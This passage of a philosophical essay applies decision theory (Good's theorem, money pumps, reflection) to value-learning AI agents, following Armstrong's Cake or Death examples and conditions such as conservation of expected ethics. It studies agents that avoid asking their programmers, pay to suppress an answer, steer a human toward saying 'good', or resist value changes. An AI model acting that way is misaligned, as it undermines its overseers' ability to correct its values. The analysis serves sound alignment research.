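home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

The preferences no longer form a circle, and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent the new order. Few people would object to this kind of repair in everyday cases. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the only other fruit is the big one. The guest isn't confused, because taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different act from taking it and leaving an orange.

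The child's preferences form a shorter circle than the traveller's if we describe the outcomes only by whether the child eats the cookie. The child prefers eating it to leaving it before anyone has said "no", and leaving it to eating it afterwards. The circle disappears if we treat eating before a "no" and eating after a "no" as different outcomes. We then recover Armstrong's utilities of 1 for eating before a "no", 0 for leaving the cookie and −1 for eating after a "no".

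### A repair that works for everyone

But the same repair also works for preferences that nobody would defend. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of certain shares when certain others are on offer. He can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, and rank one first and the other last. An agent can remove any cycle of preferences this way if it may include the rejected alternative in the description of what it chose. Broome concluded that transitivity becomes an empty requirement unless something limits how finely an agent may divide outcomes.

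Good's theorem would become nearly as empty. The bet on the two urns was worth 1 without looking and 1.5 to someone who would first learn which urn it was. If a gambler refuses to look, we can always say that he distinguishes winnings obtained after looking from winnings obtained without looking, and that having looked is worth −0.6 to him. The bet is then worth only 0.9 to him if he looks, so he is right to refuse. We could justify any refusal of free information this way. If we allow this, almost everyone maximises expected utility, including the child.

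### Broome's remedy and the Humean reply

Broome proposed treating two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them could rationally justify preferring one to the other, and as the same outcome otherwise. He calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, agents can divide outcomes as finely as they like, subject to rational requirements of indifference, which forbid a preference between two outcomes that no justifier separates. Broome regards the two conditions as essentially the same. Under either, Maurice's defence depends on whether staying at home really is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. If it is, that makes staying at home worse, and he may rank it lower. Herb has no such defence, because the other shares on offer don't affect the return on Fiat.

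Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adopts a slightly different rule, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if reason requires us to be indifferent between them. The two rules differ on outcomes so unlike each other that reason might require us not to rank them at all. Broome's rule would treat such outcomes as the same, because no preference between them is rational, while Gustafsson's treats them as different.

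Both versions imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which followers of David Hume deny. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think any pattern of preferences is rational, from moderate ones, who think no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Moderates accept consistency requirements such as transitivity. They also think it irrational to prefer the means to a worse result over the means to a better one, unless one cares about the means for their own sake. Broome argues that the moderate position fails because consistency requirements constrain people's choices only if some preferences are ruled out beforehand.

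In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier tried to save the moderate position. He pointed out that splitting the outcomes brings in further preferences, which can be inconsistent. Since Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, he must also rank home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can't reveal this preference by an ordinary choice, because staying home is cowardly when mountaineering is the alternative. But he can ask himself what he would prefer if the cowardice were removed. If he would still rather climb, his preferences are irrational even after the outcomes are split. They are also irrational if he doesn't care about cowardice and had never noticed that his preferences were circular. On this view, preferences don't have to be licensed by a list of justifiers, but Maurice must have all the preferences that his excuse implies.

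Filipović objects that Herb can easily have the extra preferences too. Mamou thinks a sensible person can also fail the test. He imagines Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle as Maurice's but for different reasons. She prefers skiing to staying at home and Rome to skiing, but she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Removing cowardice from staying at home makes no difference to her, so she fails a test designed for Maurice. Dreier could reply that in her case we should split Rome instead of home, but Mamou says agents would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational.

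Mamou's own defence of the Humean is that decision theory always assumes a description that includes everything the agent cares about. Outcomes are split before the theory applies, so the theory neither allows nor forbids splitting them. Maurice may use the description with three outcomes or four, but he can't claim that both are complete. Filipović replies that this defence still excuses Herb, because Herb cares a great deal about which alternatives are on offer.

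However, a Humean can call Herb irrational as Filipović first describes him. If his only aim is a high return, he doesn't care for its own sake which shares he turned down. Preferring Volkswagen to Fiat, Fiat to Renault, and Renault to Volkswagen then can't serve his aim. He can answer the charge only by admitting that he has a second aim. The Humean has no objection to a Herb who sincerely admits this, and it is fair to count that as a drawback of the Humean view.

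### One theft or two

Suppose the child is certain its parents would say "no". Hearing them say it would then give the child no new evidence. Must a rational child be indifferent between stealing the cookie without asking and stealing it after hearing "no"?

Someone who follows Broome and wants to show that the child is irrational must hold that reason can require indifference between two outcomes the agent distinguishes, and that hearing an answer the child was already certain of makes the theft no worse. The second claim is moral, and it is plausible if the parents are only reporting that the cookies are for guests. But if they are giving a command that creates a duty, as in Enoch's account of reason-giving, stealing after the answer is worse than stealing before it, and the child has a justifier. We therefore can't use Broome's remedy to decide whether the child may distinguish the thefts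 until we know whether the parents' refusal matters morally.

Gustafsson thinks Maurice may care about being a coward but not about the bare fact that mountaineering was the alternative. By analogy, the child may care about being disobedient but not about the bare fact that its parents have uttered a word. It would then have to be indifferent between the two thefts if they were equally disobedient, which leaves us with the same question of whether they are.

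The verdict is harder to reach when refusing an option changes how the agent feels about the alternative. In Filipović's version of Maurice's story, he would stay home and watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether this feeling is a justifier. If it is, Herb's hatred of certain pairings seems to be one as well. If it isn't, Maurice may wonder what he gains by being rational. The child may likewise enjoy the cookie less after just being told "no". That is a loss to the child, and it would be strange if taking it into account were irrational. But an agent that cares about its own discomfort and not about the wrong itself can always reduce the discomfort by staying ignorant.

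The Humean must hold that the child is rational as long as it really cares about having been told. A child that cares only about cookies and about respecting its parents' wishes, and is certain of those wishes, has no reason to treat stealing in silence differently from stealing after a "no". If it steals in silence but would obey a "no", it is mistaken about how to get what it wants, and a Humean can say so. Armstrong's child doesn't make this mistake, because it cares about being told as an end in itself. A Humean who counts that child as rational must also count as rational the gambler who dislikes having looked into the urns, provided his dislike is sincere.

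The child can make a real choice between its two thefts. It can take the cookie without asking, or it can ask, hear "no" and take it anyway. Since it ranks silent theft above leaving the cookie, and leaving the cookie above defiance, it must rank silent theft above defiance. We can check this by watching what the child does, whereas Dreier has to ask Maurice to imagine a choice he could never face.

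Filipović proposes describing outcomes coarsely, by what a person can choose and end up with regardless of the alternatives, and accepting that rational people sometimes have circular preferences. Maurice then has only one way of staying at home. But Filipović allows an outcome's history to count, and agrees with Dreier that $100 stolen is not the same as $100 received as a gift. Whether a parent has refused is also part of a theft's history, so even this stricter rule would probably let the child treat theft after a refusal and theft without one as different outcomes.

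### What indifference would achieve

Suppose that reason does require indifference. The two thefts must then have the same value in the cases where the parents would say "no", but nothing yet fixes what that value is. Call it x, and let theft with permission still be worth 1 and leaving the cookie 0. With p again the probability of a "no", we have

value of stealing in silence = (1 − p) + px

value of asking first = (1 − p) + p × (the larger of x and 0)

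Asking can no longer do harm, because Good's premise of fixed utilities holds again. If x is −1, the child asks whenever it has any doubt about the answer. If x is 1, both are worth 1, and the child steals the cookie whatever its parents say, so it has no reason to seek or avoid their answer. A child can therefore fully satisfy the requirement of indifference without caring about its parents' views at all.

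For this reason alone, someone designing an agent would need more than Broome's remedy. The designer wants x to be negative, which is a demand about what the agent should value. A requirement of rationality also applies to every agent, and an agent that violates it has reasoned badly, whereas a requirement on a designed agent depends on what its designers want it to do. They can insist that the two thefts have equal value without claiming that a person who distinguishes them is irrational, so a committed Humean could build such an agent. They can also drop this demand where answers are meant to work as commands, which they couldn't do if it were a requirement of rationality.

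Armstrong's complaint about the child is about how to design an agent that learns its values. If Broome's argument succeeded, it would strengthen the complaint by showing that the child is irrational as well as unsuitable, but Armstrong doesn't need it.

### Selling the child its ignorance

Decision theorists often try to settle what reason requires by looking for a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent where it started but poorer. Dougherty adds in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that the victim ends up "better off in no respect". Gustafsson opens his book with a new professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each exchange of contracts, so after three exchanges the professor has the original contract back but has lost $60.

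A professor who foresaw this would stop trading in time. Gustafsson therefore requires that the victim know the whole series of offers in advance, and that the exploiter know nothing the victim doesn't. He then builds a version that works even on people who plan ahead. Suppose Maurice intends to stay at home, and a travel agent announces up to three offers.

1. Maurice pays a small fee, stays at home and hears no more offers.
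2. If he declines, he may exchange staying at home for Rome.
3. If he declines again, he may exchange staying at home for mountaineering.

Maurice reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept it, since he prefers mountaineering to home. The second offer is therefore a choice between Rome and mountaineering, and he would choose Rome. The first offer is then a choice between going to Rome and paying a small fee to stay at home, and he pays the fee. He could have stayed at home for nothing by declining all three offers.

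This looks like a plain loss if staying at home is one outcome. If it is two, Maurice has bought something, because after declining all three offers he would have been at home and a coward. His fee keeps him from having to refuse the mountains. (One may suspect that paying to avoid the offer is cowardly as well, in which case he has wasted his money.)

The child would make the same purchase. Suppose the parents have told an older sister their answer, and she threatens to pass it on before the child takes the cookie unless the child pays her 0.9. The child and the sister are both certain that the answer is "no", so she isn't exploiting superior knowledge.

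| Plan | Cookie eaten | Payment | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then steal without being told | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Refuse, hear "no" and leave the cookie | No | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse, hear "no" and steal anyway | Yes | 0 | −1 |

The child pays, and would pay any price below 1. The two thefts differ in value by 2, but the limit is 1 because a child that hears "no" leaves the cookie alone. The limit would be 2 only if the child had to go through with the theft after hearing the answer.

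If we record only cookies and money, the child has behaved foolishly, because it paid 0.9 for a cookie it could have eaten for free by refusing and stealing anyway. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and on this description the child did. But if the two thefts are different outcomes, refusing would not have given the child what it paid for, and paying is the plan it likes best of those open to it. In Dougherty's terms, it is better off in one respect, since nobody has told it "no". The money pump therefore shows that the child is irrational only if we already count the two thefts as the same outcome, so it can't show that reason requires us to count them that way.

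A child who foresees the sister's demands never pays as much as 1 in total for a cookie, even if she comes back for more. Suppose she announces two demands in advance, of 0.9 each. If the child paid the first, it would also pay the second, since that would leave it 0.1 ahead from then on. But paying both would leave it at 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 overall, so it refuses the first demand, hears the answer and leaves the cookie. Ten announced demands of 0.09 would succeed, because they total only 0.9.

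A child that doesn't expect the second demand will give in to it, because the first 0.9 is already gone, and will end up at −0.8. This is worse than leaving the cookie, however we distinguish between the thefts. But the sister has now used knowledge that the child lacked, and Gustafsson's conditions rule that out. A householder can lose money in the same way to a builder who raises his price when the roof is half off, and we wouldn't conclude from this that the householder was wrong to want a roof.

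The sister extorted the single payment of 0.9, but that alone does not make it a sign of irrationality either. Anyone who prefers one thing to another will pay to stop someone from taking it away. Before the sister came along, the child could have stolen in silence for free, and now she charges it for that opportunity. Broome made a similar complaint about a money pump against Maurice, in which the exploiter offers him mountaineering just after he has paid to stay at home, and then charges him to accept. The offer makes it cowardly to stay at home, which was blameless before. Broome compared this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, and thought we could not expect rationality to protect anyone from it.

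Filipović doesn't accept the comparison. The exploiter knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and if money pumps are to show why we should obey the axioms, obeying them ought to protect us from this sort of trade. He had already used this point against Mamou in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (2023). There he argued that a Humean who lets agents describe outcomes by whatever they care about can't also rely on money pumps to justify transitivity, because the pumps involve trades of trips and contracts and ignore the finer differences. His later article extends the argument to every theory that splits outcomes, including Broome's.

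Gustafsson would reply that his argument was always meant to rely on a rule for individuating outcomes. If someone objects that paying for A is a different outcome when one could have kept A for free, he answers that rationality requires us to be indifferent to that difference. He can be fairly confident of this, because it is hard to see why anyone should care about merely having missed a free option, and much easier to see why a child might care about having defied its parents.

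Filipović also cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violate the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had turned them into money pumps. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he thinks preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation. The sister's offer matters to the designer of an artificial agent for a more practical reason. An agent that accepts it gives up 0.9 to prevent an answer that would have stopped the theft, whether or not accepting is irrational.

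## An agent choosing between cake and death

The child in the cookie example learned its rule for turning answers into values at home, but an artificial agent's designer has to write that rule. Small differences in the rule can determine whether the agent asks about its values or avoids asking. Armstrong worked through several of these differences using the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people.

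### Agents that start without knowing their values

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that very capable reinforcement learners would often work against people, because they maximise the reward they expect to receive, and maximising reward is not what people want. As an alternative, he defined value learners, which can learn and maximise a utility function they don't know at the start, as long as their designers give them an idea of what counts as evidence about it.

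*Value learners & wireheading*, a later commentary on Dewey's paper, gives the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich and doesn't know whether he is at home or at work. The drone has two candidate utility functions, one for deliveries to his home and one for deliveries to his workplace. Which of them is correct depends on where he is, and when the drone finds out, it should adopt that one. (Ordinary uncertainty about his location would do just as well here, but the case is easy to follow.)

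Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, has a value-learning agent choose the action a for which the following sum is largest:

Σᵢ P(wᵢ | e, a) Σⱼ uⱼ(wᵢ) P(C(uⱼ) | wᵢ)

Each wᵢ is a possible world, including the agent's own future actions. P(wᵢ | e, a) is the probability that wᵢ is the actual world if the agent has seen evidence e and takes action a. The uⱼ are the candidate utility functions, and uⱼ(wᵢ) is how good the world wᵢ is according to uⱼ. C(uⱼ) is the statement that uⱼ is the correct utility function, so P(C(uⱼ) | wᵢ) is the probability that uⱼ is correct, given that the agent lives in wᵢ. In each world these probabilities add up to 1.

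The last term contains everything about how the agent learns its values. In *Value loading*, Dewey illustrates it with an agent that trusts its programmers completely. If they have said that cake is better than death, the utility function that prefers cake has probability 1 of being correct, and if they have said the opposite, it has probability 0. "Correct" has no deeper meaning than this. Armstrong calls a fact moral if the designers have programmed the agent to treat it as relevant to its morality. He also allows for worlds in which the probabilities stay between 0 and 1 even after the agent has collected all the moral information.

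A reader of *Value loading* noticed that the inner sum depends only on the world. If we call it U(wᵢ), the agent is maximising Σᵢ P(wᵢ | e, a) U(wᵢ), which is ordinary expected utility with a utility function written in a complicated way. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same observation about Dewey's own formalism. An agent that follows the formula therefore can't violate expected-utility theory by refusing to ask about its values. If it refuses, it does so because its designers let U, the value of a world, depend on what people have said in that world.

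Armstrong took his test case from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent gives probability 0.5 to a utility function that counts cakes and 0.5 to one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is right without losing any utility, and the answer will settle the question. If it doesn't ask, baking a cake has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and causing three deaths has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills three people.

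Good's theorem implies that the agent should ask. If we treat "cake is correct" and "death is correct" as two states of the world, an agent that asks will bake if cake is correct and kill if death is correct, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

### Judging later choices by present values

*Cake, or death!* (2012), the post in which Armstrong introduced this agent, begins with a mistake in an early version of the formula, which used P(C(u) | e, a) instead of P(C(u) | w). P(C(u) | e, a) is the probability that u is correct given the agent's present evidence and the action it is considering, so it is the same in every world the action might lead to. An agent that is considering asking doesn't know what answer it will hear, so it gives cake and death a weight of 0.5 each, even when evaluating the world in which the programmer has said "cake".

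| | Hears "cake", bakes one | Hears "death", causes three | Asking (average) | Not asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By its present values | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

With the slip, the agent compares 1 with 1.5 and doesn't ask. With P(C(u) | w) restored, it compares 2 with 1.5 and asks.

Armstrong called this the naive Cake or Death problem. If the agent hears "cake", it will bake a cake worth 0.5 by its present values, when it could have caused deaths worth 1.5 by those same values. Like Skyrms's compulsive loser, the agent expects to choose badly after learning more, so Good's theorem doesn't apply to it.

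The refusal is consistent with expected-utility theory. Someone who really valued cakes and deaths equally, and who knew that a conversation would make him value only cakes, would be right to avoid the conversation. But the designers of a value learner intend its current mixture of values as a guess about the correct utility function, and the agent should revise that guess when it gets better information.

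The sandwich drone can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1. By the drone's present values, either destination is worth 0.5 whether or not it knows where the man is, so it wouldn't give up even 0.01 to find out. By the values it will have once it knows, finding out is worth 0.99 after subtracting that 0.01. Armstrong thought the mistake was obvious in a toy model but easy to make without noticing, and that it would generally lead an agent to resist changes to its values.

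### An answer the agent already knows

Even with the correct formula, the agent can have a reason not to ask. Suppose it works out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake" if asked. Its values change only when it hears the answer, so until it asks, they stay evenly split between cake and death. The function U from above gives the value of each product to the agent in each situation.

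| | One cake | Three deaths |
|---|---|---|
| It asked and heard "cake" | 1 | 0 |
| It asked and heard "death" | 0 | 3 |
| It did not ask | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the agent asks, it is certain to hear "cake", and its best option is then to bake one, for a value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths for a value of 1.5, so it stays silent and causes them. Armstrong called this the sophisticated Cake or Death problem.

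The agent falls outside Good's theorem for the same reason as the child with the cookie. Once it has asked, it can still cause three deaths, but it no longer values them. It would give up as much as 0.5 units of utility to stop the programmer from speaking.

The agent would also make sacrifices to hear an answer that suits it. If it could make three cakes or one death, and still expected to hear "cake", asking would have an expected utility of 3 and not asking 1.5. It would therefore give up as much as 1.5 to have someone confirm the answer it already expected. Armstrong warned that the sacrifice could include very painful effects on humanity.

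The agent can refuse to ask even when it is uncertain of the answer. With the original options, if it expects "cake" with probability q, asking is worth q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, while silence is still worth 1.5. It asks if q is below 0.75 and stays silent if q is higher.

To exclude this behaviour, Armstrong required that for every candidate utility function u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

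The left side is the probability of C(u) that the agent expects to have, on average, after doing a. Armstrong called the condition conservation of expected ethics. An agent that satisfies it can still change its mind completely. For example, asking may move the probability that cake is correct from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, provided the agent considers those two outcomes equally likely beforehand.

The agent that knows the answer breaks the condition, because asking would certainly raise its probability that "cake is correct" from 0.5 to 1. Suppose its designers fix this by making the probability 1 as soon as the agent knows what the programmer would say. Then, even without asking, a cake is worth 1 and three deaths are worth 0. Not asking is therefore worth 1, the same as asking, and the agent bakes a cake either way.

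If the agent is only 0.9 sure of hearing "cake", the repair gives it a positive reason to ask. Asking is still worth 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. Not asking was worth 1.5 before the repair, but now baking without asking is worth 0.9 and killing without asking is worth 0.3. Asking therefore gains 0.3 over baking without asking, which is the ordinary value of free information.

The equation alone doesn't determine the direction of the repair. An agent that ignored its programmer and stayed at 0.5 after hearing "cake" would also satisfy it, and would kill three people whether or not it had asked. A reader of *Cake, or death!* proposed that the agent use the probabilities it would have after asking even when it evaluates not asking. This settles the direction when there is one adviser. For several advisers, the same reader suggested that the agent needs a single distribution over the candidate utility functions,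 which it updates whenever its expectations about what the advisers will say change.

All these figures also assume that a death counts for as much under one utility function as a cake does under the other. Dewey listed adding up different utility functions among the hard problems of the approach, and here the scale affects whether the agent asks. If a death counted for half as much, silence would be worth 0.75 to the agent that expects to hear "cake", and it would ask. But it would still break the condition, and it would stay silent again if the deaths became a little easier to cause.

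### When the moral option is the hard one

Armstrong found that an agent can satisfy the condition and still avoid moral information. Suppose it can make either three of one product or one of the other, and will find out which product it can make three of before it has to choose. If it learns nothing else, it will make three of that product, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 because its values are still evenly divided.

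Suppose that a reliable source will tell the agent, if it asks, that the moral option is the hard one. Once the agent also finds out which option is hard, it will make one of that product, for a value of 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent again prefers not to ask. If the source were going to say that the moral option was the easy one, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would strongly prefer to ask.

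The unconditional condition doesn't exclude this, because the case is symmetrical between cake and death. The sentence "the moral option is the hard one" leaves the probability of each utility function at 0.5. When the agent learns which option is hard, one probability goes to 1 and the other to 0. Beforehand, it considers both outcomes equally likely, so the expected probability of each utility function is still 0.5.

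Asking does change how the moral question and the factual question go together.

| | Cake is correct | Death is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking, cake is easy | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Not asking, death is easy | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asking, cake is easy | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asking, death is easy | 0.5 | 0 |

Whether or not the agent asks, each utility function has a total probability of 0.5, and each product has a total probability of 0.5 of being the easy one. But asking lowers the probability that the easy product is also the right one from 0.5 to 0. The value of an act depends on both the utility function and which product is easy, so the states that matter in Good's theorem are combinations of the two. Asking changes the probabilities of these combinations, which one of Good's premises rules out.

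Armstrong's remedy was to apply the condition separately under every fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

If h is true whatever happens, as with "cake is either easy or hard", the condition reduces to the unconditional one. Now let h be "death is easy". If the agent asks, the probability that death is correct given h is 0, so it must also be 0 if the agent doesn't ask. When death is easy, three deaths are therefore worth 0 and one cake is worth 1. The same holds with cake and death swapped. Not asking is then worth 1, the same as asking, so the agent no longer gains 0.5 by not asking.

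Moral information can still have value under the conditional version. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of the source's possible answers, "the hard one" and "the easy one". Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, while not asking is worth 1.5. The two possible answers also cancel out in the table, so each combination keeps its probability of 0.25 and the agent satisfies the condition.

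### The reflection principle

Armstrong modelled his conditions on the conservation of expected evidence, which he considered closely akin to a principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* states van Fraassen's reflection principle in one line. If an agent thinks it possible that its later probability for H will be r, then

P(H | my later probability for H is r) = r

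Averaging over the possible values of r gives the version of the principle that Briggs introduces in *Distorted Reflection*, which says that present credence should equal expected future credence. Skyrms's condition for regarding a coming change of opinion as learning, which was enough to prove Good's theorem, has the same form as van Fraassen's formula.

Armstrong moved from probabilities to values by saying that an agent that knows its future values should have them now. But an agent can obey van Fraassen's principle and still break Armstrong's condition. One example is the agent that knows it would hear "cake" and has firmly decided not to ask. Its probability that cake is correct is 0.5 now and, as it knows, will be 0.5 later. If it had firmly decided to ask, the probability would be 1 now and 1 later. Both cases satisfy van Fraassen's principle because the present and future probabilities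 match, but Armstrong's condition also requires the probability to be the same in both cases.

Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates reflection is open to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss. An agent that obeys reflection can't be exploited this way, even if it refuses to ask the moral question, so the argument doesn't support Armstrong's requirement. Designers have to want the requirement for its own sake, as they did with the child.

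According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers regard van Fraassen's principle as implausible, partly because people sometimes know that their later opinions will result from misleading evidence. A value learner can have the same problem. If it knows that a bakery has bribed the programmer to say "cake", it shouldn't start valuing cake when it foresees that answer or when it hears it. Its probability that cake is right can stay at 0.5 throughout, so Armstrong's condition holds. Designers have an advantage over van Fraassen's critics because they write the rule for how the agent responds to the answer, and they can make it discount a bribe.

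Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that a shift from one's present probabilities to a set of possible later ones can be represented as learning by conditionalization if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects them. This offers only limited reassurance about a value learner, because the child with the cookie also learns by conditionalization when it hears "no".

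A recent counterpart of Good's theorem depends on a similar principle. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) consider an agent that thinks more carefully about one of its options. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each at first sees only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so some ways of dividing it are better than others. Suppose an agent values dividing an orange at 5, and on reflection finds two equally likely ways of doing so, worth 8 and 2. The average is still 5, but the agent can now choose the one worth 8.

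London and Mohseni prove that such refinement has strictly positive expected value if it is free, the agent refines one of its best options, and the agent thinks the finer options may differ in value. Their proof also requires the "refinement reflection principle", that the agent's present value for an option equals the value it expects to give that option after reflection. They impose this principle instead of deriving it from the agent's preferences, much as Armstrong imposed his.

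Their theorem is about an agent that clarifies its own commitments, not one that hears an answer from a programmer, but the same test detects both of the problems that remain under the correct formula. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" values three deaths at 1.5 and expects to value them at 0 after asking. With the hard option, the problem appears in the values of actions but not in the probabilities of the two utility functions. Before asking, the agent values "make as many cakes as possible" at 1, because it expects to make two cakes on average and thinks there is an even chance that cakes are the right product. It expects to value the plan at only 0.5 after asking, because cakes will be right only if it can make just one. Armstrong had defined the sophisticated problem as a gap of this kind, between an action's present value and its expected later value.

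### What a possible world includes

One reader of *Cake, or death!* didn't see how the agent could know the answer and remain undecided. In a world where death is right, the programmer would say "death", so an agent that has worked out that the programmer will say "cake" can conclude that it is in the world where cake is right. The reply was that an agent that doesn't ask is in a different world from either of these, one where nobody has said anything.

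The reader then explained that Armstrong meant something different by "world". Armstrong's worlds contain everything that actually happens. The reader's worlds also specify what would happen under each strategy the agent might follow, and so include what the programmer would say if asked. In the reader's view, the problem seems to go away if we use the second kind of world.

The calculation supports this. Suppose the programmer would say "cake" in one world and "death" in another, and the answer he would give determines which utility function is correct. An agent that knows he would say "cake" knows it is in the first world, whether or not it asks. In that world a cake is worth 1 and three deaths are worth 0, so asking and staying silent are both worth 1. If the agent instead thinks the two worlds are equally likely, asking is worth 2 and staying silent is worth 1.5, as Good's theorem requires.

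The reader's proposal and Armstrong's conditions are close relatives, though the proposal does more than the unconditional one. Suppose the probability of each world is the same whatever the agent does, and suppose correctness depends only on the world. Then for any fact h about the world, the probability that u is correct is

P(C(u) | h) = Σᵢ P(wᵢ | h) P(C(u) | wᵢ)

Both of Armstrong's conditions hold because the agent's action doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The unconditional condition doesn't guarantee such worlds, because the agent that avoids hearing about the hard option also satisfies it. The conditional one comes much closer to guaranteeing them. If h can be "the programmer would say 'cake' if asked", then the probability that cake is correct given h is the same whether or not the agent asks, which is what the reader had in mind.

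However, larger worlds don't solve the problem if correctness can also depend on what the agent does in them, as it does under the cookie child's rule. The reader's proposal works because the formula makes correctness depend only on the world, which here doesn't include the agent's choice. The proposal therefore adds the same structure as Armstrong's conditional requirement, but puts it in the description of the worlds instead of in a separate equation. If the programmer would answer differently depending on how or when the agent asked, each world would contain several would-be answers, and designers would have to decide which one counts.

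The reader called theories with such worlds Cartesian because they leave the process that makes the decision out of the world it is deciding about. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent. It considers complete models of everything outside itself but doesn't represent its own computations as part of the world, so it might not predict any harm from dropping a hammer on its own head. This separation is convenient for a designer who wants moral facts to be independent of the agent's choices, but a real machine's choices are events in the world.

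### News an agent would rather not hear

Other readers thought that no Bayesian could behave like Armstrong's agent, because Bayesians don't avoid bad news. One of them imagined an agent that knows an action will have a utility of 0.1 or 1, with equal probability. A trusted person tells it that the utility is 0.1. The agent's expectation falls from 0.55 to 0.1, but it has no reason to wish it had stopped the person from speaking, because the utility would still have been 0.1.

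Armstrong agreed that this was true of standard Bayesian agents, but replied that value-learning agents behave differently. He gave the example of a human who tells an AI that saying "good" will make the AI's action good and give it the corresponding values, while saying "bad" will do the reverse. The AI would have a motive to get the human to say "good". Similarly, the agent that avoids hearing about the hard option secures something it values at 1.5. Given how it values worlds, the loss happens only if it hears the sentence, so it isn't hiding from a loss that has already happened.

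Armstrong attributed the difference to such agents following a "dynamic construct" instead of a utility function. This is misleading, since we have seen that his formula gives the agent a fixed utility function over complete worlds. How much the agent values cakes and deaths changes over time. The agent avoids the sentence for the same reason anyone avoids an event that makes things worse.

A further objection was that designers could translate every statement about values into a factual one. For example, they could stipulate that things are good if they are tasty, and leave the agent unsure only whether cake or death is tasty. The agent would then have no more reason to avoid moral information than any other factual information. This is correct, but the translation assumes that whether cake is tasty does not depend on what anyone says, which is the independence Armstrong asked for in the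 cookie case.

### Conditions without a design

Armstrong thought that his formula and the conditional requirement together captured the intuitive idea of a value learner with no motive to manipulate what it learns. Such an agent wouldn't avoid free information about values, facts or combinations of the two. It would want to know what was right only to act better, so if it couldn't affect the world, it wouldn't care whether it found out.

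Designers may want more than this, especially from a new agent with a lot to learn. But if they make the agent value moral knowledge, it would again have a reason to avoid a teacher it expects to contradict its earlier ones and so make it "unlearn" some of its values. Armstrong suggested starting from an agent that satisfies his conditions, so that designers could estimate the effect of the extra motive precisely and weigh it against the benefits.

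He also suspected that the conditional requirement might be too strong to be useful, and that designers might have to restrict the facts to which it applies. The requirement fails, for example, when h is "the agent bakes a cake" and the agent is the original one, which has no idea what the programmer will say and is right to ask. If it asks, it bakes only after hearing "cake", so given h it is certain that cake is correct. If it doesn't ask, it would bake only by accident, which would leave the probability that cake is correct at 0.5. The two probabilities differ even though the agent is learning as it should. In a version from the previous year, Armstrong had limited the requirement to events independent of the actions under comparison, which excludes this example.

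The larger difficulty was that Armstrong had described what the agent must be like, but wrote that it "isn't clear how to design such an agent". One idea was to start with rough probabilities for the candidate utility functions and the relevant facts, then adjust them until the required equalities held. He didn't know whether this could work in general, or whether a few extreme values would distort the result. The rest of the paper is about a different kind of agent, whose designers adjust its utility each time its values change so that it neither gains nor loses from the change.

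## A child who can ask either of two parents

Armstrong returned to the design of value-learning agents with three DeepMind researchers in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020). The paper considers an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. Designers usually have an agent finish learning its goal before it starts to act on it. If learning and acting overlap, the agent can raise its score by influencing what people tell it.

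The running example is a child choosing a career. The child's goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every complete history of actions and observations, as a utility function does. One candidate function rewards becoming a banker and the other rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 if it turns out that it should be a banker and 1 if it should be a doctor. To find out, it asks one of its parents. Either parent will give a definite answer that settles which career is right.

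### One rule and three sets of beliefs

Armstrong and his colleagues define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability after every complete history. The child's rule is to adopt the career named by whichever parent it asks. Whether the child can exploit this rule depends on what it expects its parents to say. The four possible worlds are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give, the second is the answer the father would give, and B and D stand for "banker" and "doctor".

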